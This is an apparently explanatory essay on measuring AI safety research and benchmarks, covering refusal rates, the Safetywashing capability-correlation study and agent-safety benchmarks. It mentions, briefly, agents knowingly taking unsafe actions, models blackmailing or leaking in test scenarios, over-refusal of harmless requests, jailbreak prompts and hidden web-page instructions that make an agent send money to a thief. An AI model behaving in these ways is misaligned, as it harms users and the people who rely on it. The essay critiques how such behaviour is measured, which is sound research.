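A funder that needs to know the size of a field can improve a keyword count by reading two random samples, one of papers that contain the keyword and one of papers that don't. Suppose a search for "safety" returns 10,000 papers, and 100,000 other AI papers don't contain the word. If the funder's staff read 200 of the 10,000 and find that 90 are about the safety of AI, the share is 45%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The search has therefore found between 3,800 and 5,200 relevant papers.

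The staff also need to know what the search missed. If they read the abstracts of 500 of the other 100,000 papers and find 5 relevant ones, the best estimate is 1,000 missed papers, but the true number could be anywhere from about 300 to 2,300. This estimate is more uncertain than the estimate of relevant papers in the search results. Both estimates depend on a written definition of "relevant", so two funders with different definitions could read the same 700 abstracts and reach different totals.

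A funder can learn what kind of evidence researchers produce by classifying papers by their content, but not by counting keywords. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers included a study with people, compared with about 10% of ethics papers, and 0.4% included an audit, compared with 5%. These figures suggest that if a foundation wants to know how a chatbot affects its users, a call for "AI safety" research is likely to bring in mostly benchmark scores unless the foundation asks for something else.

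These counts do not show whether a subject deserves more money. Few conference papers cover deception or biological risk, perhaps because the fields are neglected, but some work on biological risk may be too dangerous to publish. The funder would have to ask the companies and institutes what they are already doing, because databases of papers do not include their unpublished work.

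## One test result read under each label

Readers can agree on what a study measured and still draw different conclusions from it. Suppose a laboratory sends a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests, once each, and the chatbot refuses 980. Results in this form are common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates.

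### What each reader learns from 980 refusals

A safety engineer would read the result as a failure rate of 2%. With 1,000 requests, the 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. This interval assumes that the list is a random sample of the harmful requests people make, which it probably isn't, because researchers usually write such lists themselves.

Yu and colleagues propose a partial correction. They multiply the share of one kind of request that a chatbot fails to refuse by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of the self-harm requests in one benchmark, which is close to the invented rate. About 5 in 10,000 requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were of this kind. The estimate is 0.022 × 0.0005, or about one failure in 90,000 requests. For hateful content, the model refused 95.1% of requests,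 and such requests were nearly three times as common in WildChat, which gives about one failure in 15,000.

The engineer would also want to know how bad the 20 failures were. If 19 answers were crude jokes and one was a workable recipe for poison, the 2% failure rate would not reflect the difference. Of the 210 benchmarks, only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

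A security researcher would treat the 2% as an attacker's chance of success on each try. The probability that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is then 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Because the failure rate is uncertain, this probability could be anywhere from 73% to 96%.

It is doubtful that repeated attempts at a request are independent. The laboratory sent each request only once, so it cannot tell whether every request has a 2% chance of success or whether 20 requests always work and the other 980 never do. If 20 always work, someone who wants one of those answers gets it on the first try, and repeating any other request 100 times gains nothing. The laboratory could find out by sending each request 50 times, but its test would still not include an attacker who rewords requests after a refusal.

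A researcher concerned with catastrophe would learn little about the chatbot's goals from this result. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It compares models' scores on AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks, with two other measures, after adjusting for how well the models did on two knowledge tests. On a scale from −1 to +1, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, but only +0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With 19 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, but the result gives no reason to treat refusals as a measure of a model's aims.

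A refusal in conversation may also be a poor guide to what a model does with tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports that several independent teams saw agents recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway.

Someone assessing trustworthy AI would have evidence on safety and perhaps security, but none on the rest of NIST's seven characteristics, such as privacy and fairness. The assessor would also ask what share of harmless requests the chatbot refuses. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

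A scholar of responsible AI would ask who decided what counts as harmful. A list of harmful questions might include how to take an illegal drug more safely, which a public health worker would want the chatbot to answer. The scholar would also ask who read the 20 bad answers and whether that person could have delayed the release. An official who uses "security" in the national sense would check the same 20 answers for help with weapons or cyberattacks and might ignore the rest.

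### Four errors that follow from swapping labels

Describing the 980 refusals as proof that the chatbot is secure turns an average-case result into a worst-case claim. Wang and colleagues tried one well-known jailbreak, a role-play prompt, on 22 models, and 11 refused every request. When the researchers averaged the scores over three jailbreaks, no model kept a perfect score. A company that had tested only the role-play prompt could have truthfully reported a perfect result, and many customers would have taken it to cover other attacks. Researchers working on image models made a similar mistake when they tested defences only against attacks that did not take those defences into account.

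Companies can also present a narrow test as evidence of general safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. An ambiguous question might mention that Maria and John both go to the gym and then ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. In the "disambiguated" questions, the passage includes the information needed, so a model mostly needs to read well. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used scores on the disambiguated questions as a safety measure, although BBQ's designers had meant them as a comparison for the ambiguous ones.

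Two years later, Desai and colleagues found a related problem with BBQ accuracy, which commercial developers often report as their only measure of bias. Its ranking of models resembles rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. The fairness part of DecodingTrust, the benchmark from Bo Li and her colleagues, had a similar weakness. It asks a model to predict from a person's race, gender, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, and lowers the model's score if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore score worse. Scores on this test were more closely related to scores on knowledge tests than to scores on other bias tests.

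Work that reviewers judged by the wrong standard is harder to document, because most reviews are confidential. If the laboratory sent its 980 refusals to a security conference, the reviewers would probably reject the paper for lacking an attacker, while a safety workshop might accept it. AAAI's alignment track had its own criteria and allowed no transfers, so authors could get stuck in the wrong track. The closest thing to an actual case is the unsourced quotation on Lin's slide about declined proposals for secure learning-enabled systems.

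A scoring rule can also apply the wrong standard. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of unsafe records that the model caught. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.527 on the first measure and 1 on the second, and so an F1 score of

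2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Someone who cares only about missed dangers might accept the rule, but a hospital that wants a usable monitor would not.

The fourth error is to win a grant for one aim and spend it on another. Ren and colleagues list grant applications, public relations, and the habit of treating anything by a well-known safety team as safety research as the three causes of safetywashing, which means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They describe why researchers would be tempted to reframe their work, but give no example of a grant spent this way. Their closest example is scalable oversight, where researchers often test their methods on sets of difficult questions. Ren and colleagues argue that many of these methods are really ways to answer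 more questions correctly. If so, money meant for supervising advanced systems may have gone toward making systems more capable.

### The Safetywashing experiment

A team that included Ren, Dan Hendrycks and several colleagues from the Center for AI Safety wanted to know whether tests presented as safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread. They then looked for the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component:

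capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z*₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first test and *w*₁ is that test's weight. The resulting single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the models. Llama-3 70B Instruct, a large model from Meta, scored 4.58, while a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which, if no models tie, is

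*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues write this as 80%.

For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of two American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%. Their own tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treated any correlation below 40% as low.

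| Intended subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Bias, when the passage settles the question | BBQ, disambiguated | 76.8% |
| Bias, when the passage leaves it open | BBQ, ambiguous | −37.3% |
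| Refusing despite an added string of gibberish | GCG attack | −28.4% |
| Naming altered photographs correctly | PGD attack | −41.8% |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A developer could raise the score on those by training a larger model, and then announce an improvement in safety. More capable models were no better at resisting attacks on chatbots or altered photographs of the kind that Madry's group studied, and tended to do slightly worse. For the photographs, Ren and colleagues used separate image models and measured capability by ordinary accuracy.

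The choice of formula can decide which group a benchmark falls into. A well-calibrated model is correct on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, adds calibration error to a term that depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both have a calibration error of 0. In the version of the score that Ren and colleagues analyse, the accuracy term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the weaker model looks less honest about its uncertainty. Across language models, this score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

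### Objections and later results

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Scoring models by coin toss would also produce a correlation near zero.

A property with a high correlation can still matter for safety. A more accurate pedestrian detector, for example, can prevent deaths. Ren and colleagues answer that developers will pursue this kind of progress anyway, so researchers should work on flaws that larger models will not fix. A conference listing titled the same study *Quantifying the Bitter Lesson*, after the observation that AI methods that can use growing computing power tend to overtake the rest. NSF had taken a similar position in 2023, when it excluded projects that would improve safety mainly through accuracy. The argument is a good one for deciding where to spend public money, but a hospital choosing a diagnostic model should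 still want the accurate one.

Some of the benchmarks are also poor proxies for the fields they represent. The GPQA paper presents its graduate-level science questions as difficult material for experiments on oversight. It does not present a high score as proof that anyone could supervise the model, so it is unsurprising that the score tracks capability. MT-Bench measures whether people would prefer a model's answers, whereas the Alignment Project in Britain funds research on keeping systems under human control. Ren and colleagues conclude that "alignment" benchmarks mostly measure capability, but someone who uses the word in the Alignment Project's sense could accept all their measurements and reject that conclusion.

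The sample was also small. Even if all 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 70%, and models from the same family are not fully independent. Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful tasks were worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

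The larger panel also showed that agent-safety benchmarks are not interchangeable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but was the worst at recognising harmless records, because it called nearly everything unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model may score well by being incompetent. Developers could easily have chosen a different model depending on which of these scores they used.

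Desai and colleagues ran the broadest of the later tests, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They excluded eight benchmarks that could not separate the models well or gave unreliable rankings, and grouped the rest by what their designers said they measured. Within the groups for refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, correlations between benchmarks were often near or below zero. A model whose laboratory reports 98% on one refusal benchmark may therefore rank quite differently on another.

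They also found that a test's format can matter more than its subject. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal benchmarks in which models write their own answers and another model marks them. Ren and colleagues used several multiple-choice tests to measure both capability and safety, so the shared format may explain part of the agreement they found. Desai and colleagues caution that a weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several things.

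Together, these results support the narrower claim in *Safetywashing*, that nobody can tell from a benchmark's name whether it measures more than general ability. They are less useful for compiling a fixed list of genuine safety benchmarks.

### Agreeing on the words

One remedy is a shared vocabulary. For *AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda from July 2026, 14 workshop participants scored the importance of each proposal and seven other experts judged its difficulty. To rank the proposals by cost-effectiveness, the organisers combined these scores with an estimate of how much others were already doing. Shared terminology came ninth in that ranking but was not among the ten most important proposals, so the participants seem to have regarded it as useful and easy rather than urgent. With only 14 people scoring importance, a different group might have left it out of both lists.

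The agenda suggests a glossary that editors keep up to date, workshops for researchers from different fields, surveys of how people use the terms, and tests of whether new definitions help readers understand them. It also warns against "premature standardization" and points out that some disputes about words are disputes about aims. A glossary would not have settled, for example, whether the UK's AI Security Institute should work on bias. Several contributors to the agenda work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and disclose that some of the recommendations could bring it business. The glossary probably would not, so the conflict of interest matters less for that proposal.

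Companies have also written their own definitions. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines safety as helping systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values, which is close to what NIST calls trustworthiness. The report treats safety and security as complementary, but shortens the framework's name to "AI Security Framework", which omits "safety".

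In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI, instead define safety as the broad aim of preventing unacceptable outcomes, whether by accident or attack. Security is the part of safety that protects the system from adversaries, and trustworthiness combines both with testing and audits. Later, after showing that safety and security failures can both hurt users, they say they will use the terms "interchangeably".

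If an AI agent reads hidden instructions on a web page and sends a customer's money to a thief, this is mainly a security problem under Cisco's definitions, but a security failure that causes a safety harm under NVIDIA's. Both readings are reasonable, but a bank that buys "safety" from one supplier and "security" from another might pay for the same protection twice or not get it at all.

### Stating the harm, the cause and the evidence

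A laboratory can avoid much of this confusion without waiting for others to agree on what the labels mean. It could report the invented result by saying that it studied answers that would help someone commit fraud or violence, and that it considered only users who ask for them directly. It could then say that, according to two human judges, one version of the chatbot complied with 20 of 1,000 requests, each sent once. It could add that nobody tried to get round a refusal and that it did not test harmless requests. A security researcher would see that the result does not cover jailbreaks, and the bank would know which protection it still lacked.

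Benchmark researchers make similar recommendations. Wang and colleagues ask that each safety score be reported with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were included. Ren and colleagues want designers of new safety benchmarks to report how scores correlate with capability. Yu and colleagues want designers to list the risks their tests leave out. Only 34% of the benchmarks they reviewed did this.

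A plain statement does not settle whether the list of harmful requests was fair, although it gives critics something definite to dispute. It is also too long for a grant database or the name of a conference track, so researchers will still need labels to find one another. There is not yet good evidence that readers understand such statements better. Researchers could check this with the comprehension tests that the agenda proposes for glossaries. They could give some programme officers only the label and the score, give others the full statement, and ask both groups what the chatbot would do when someone attacked it.
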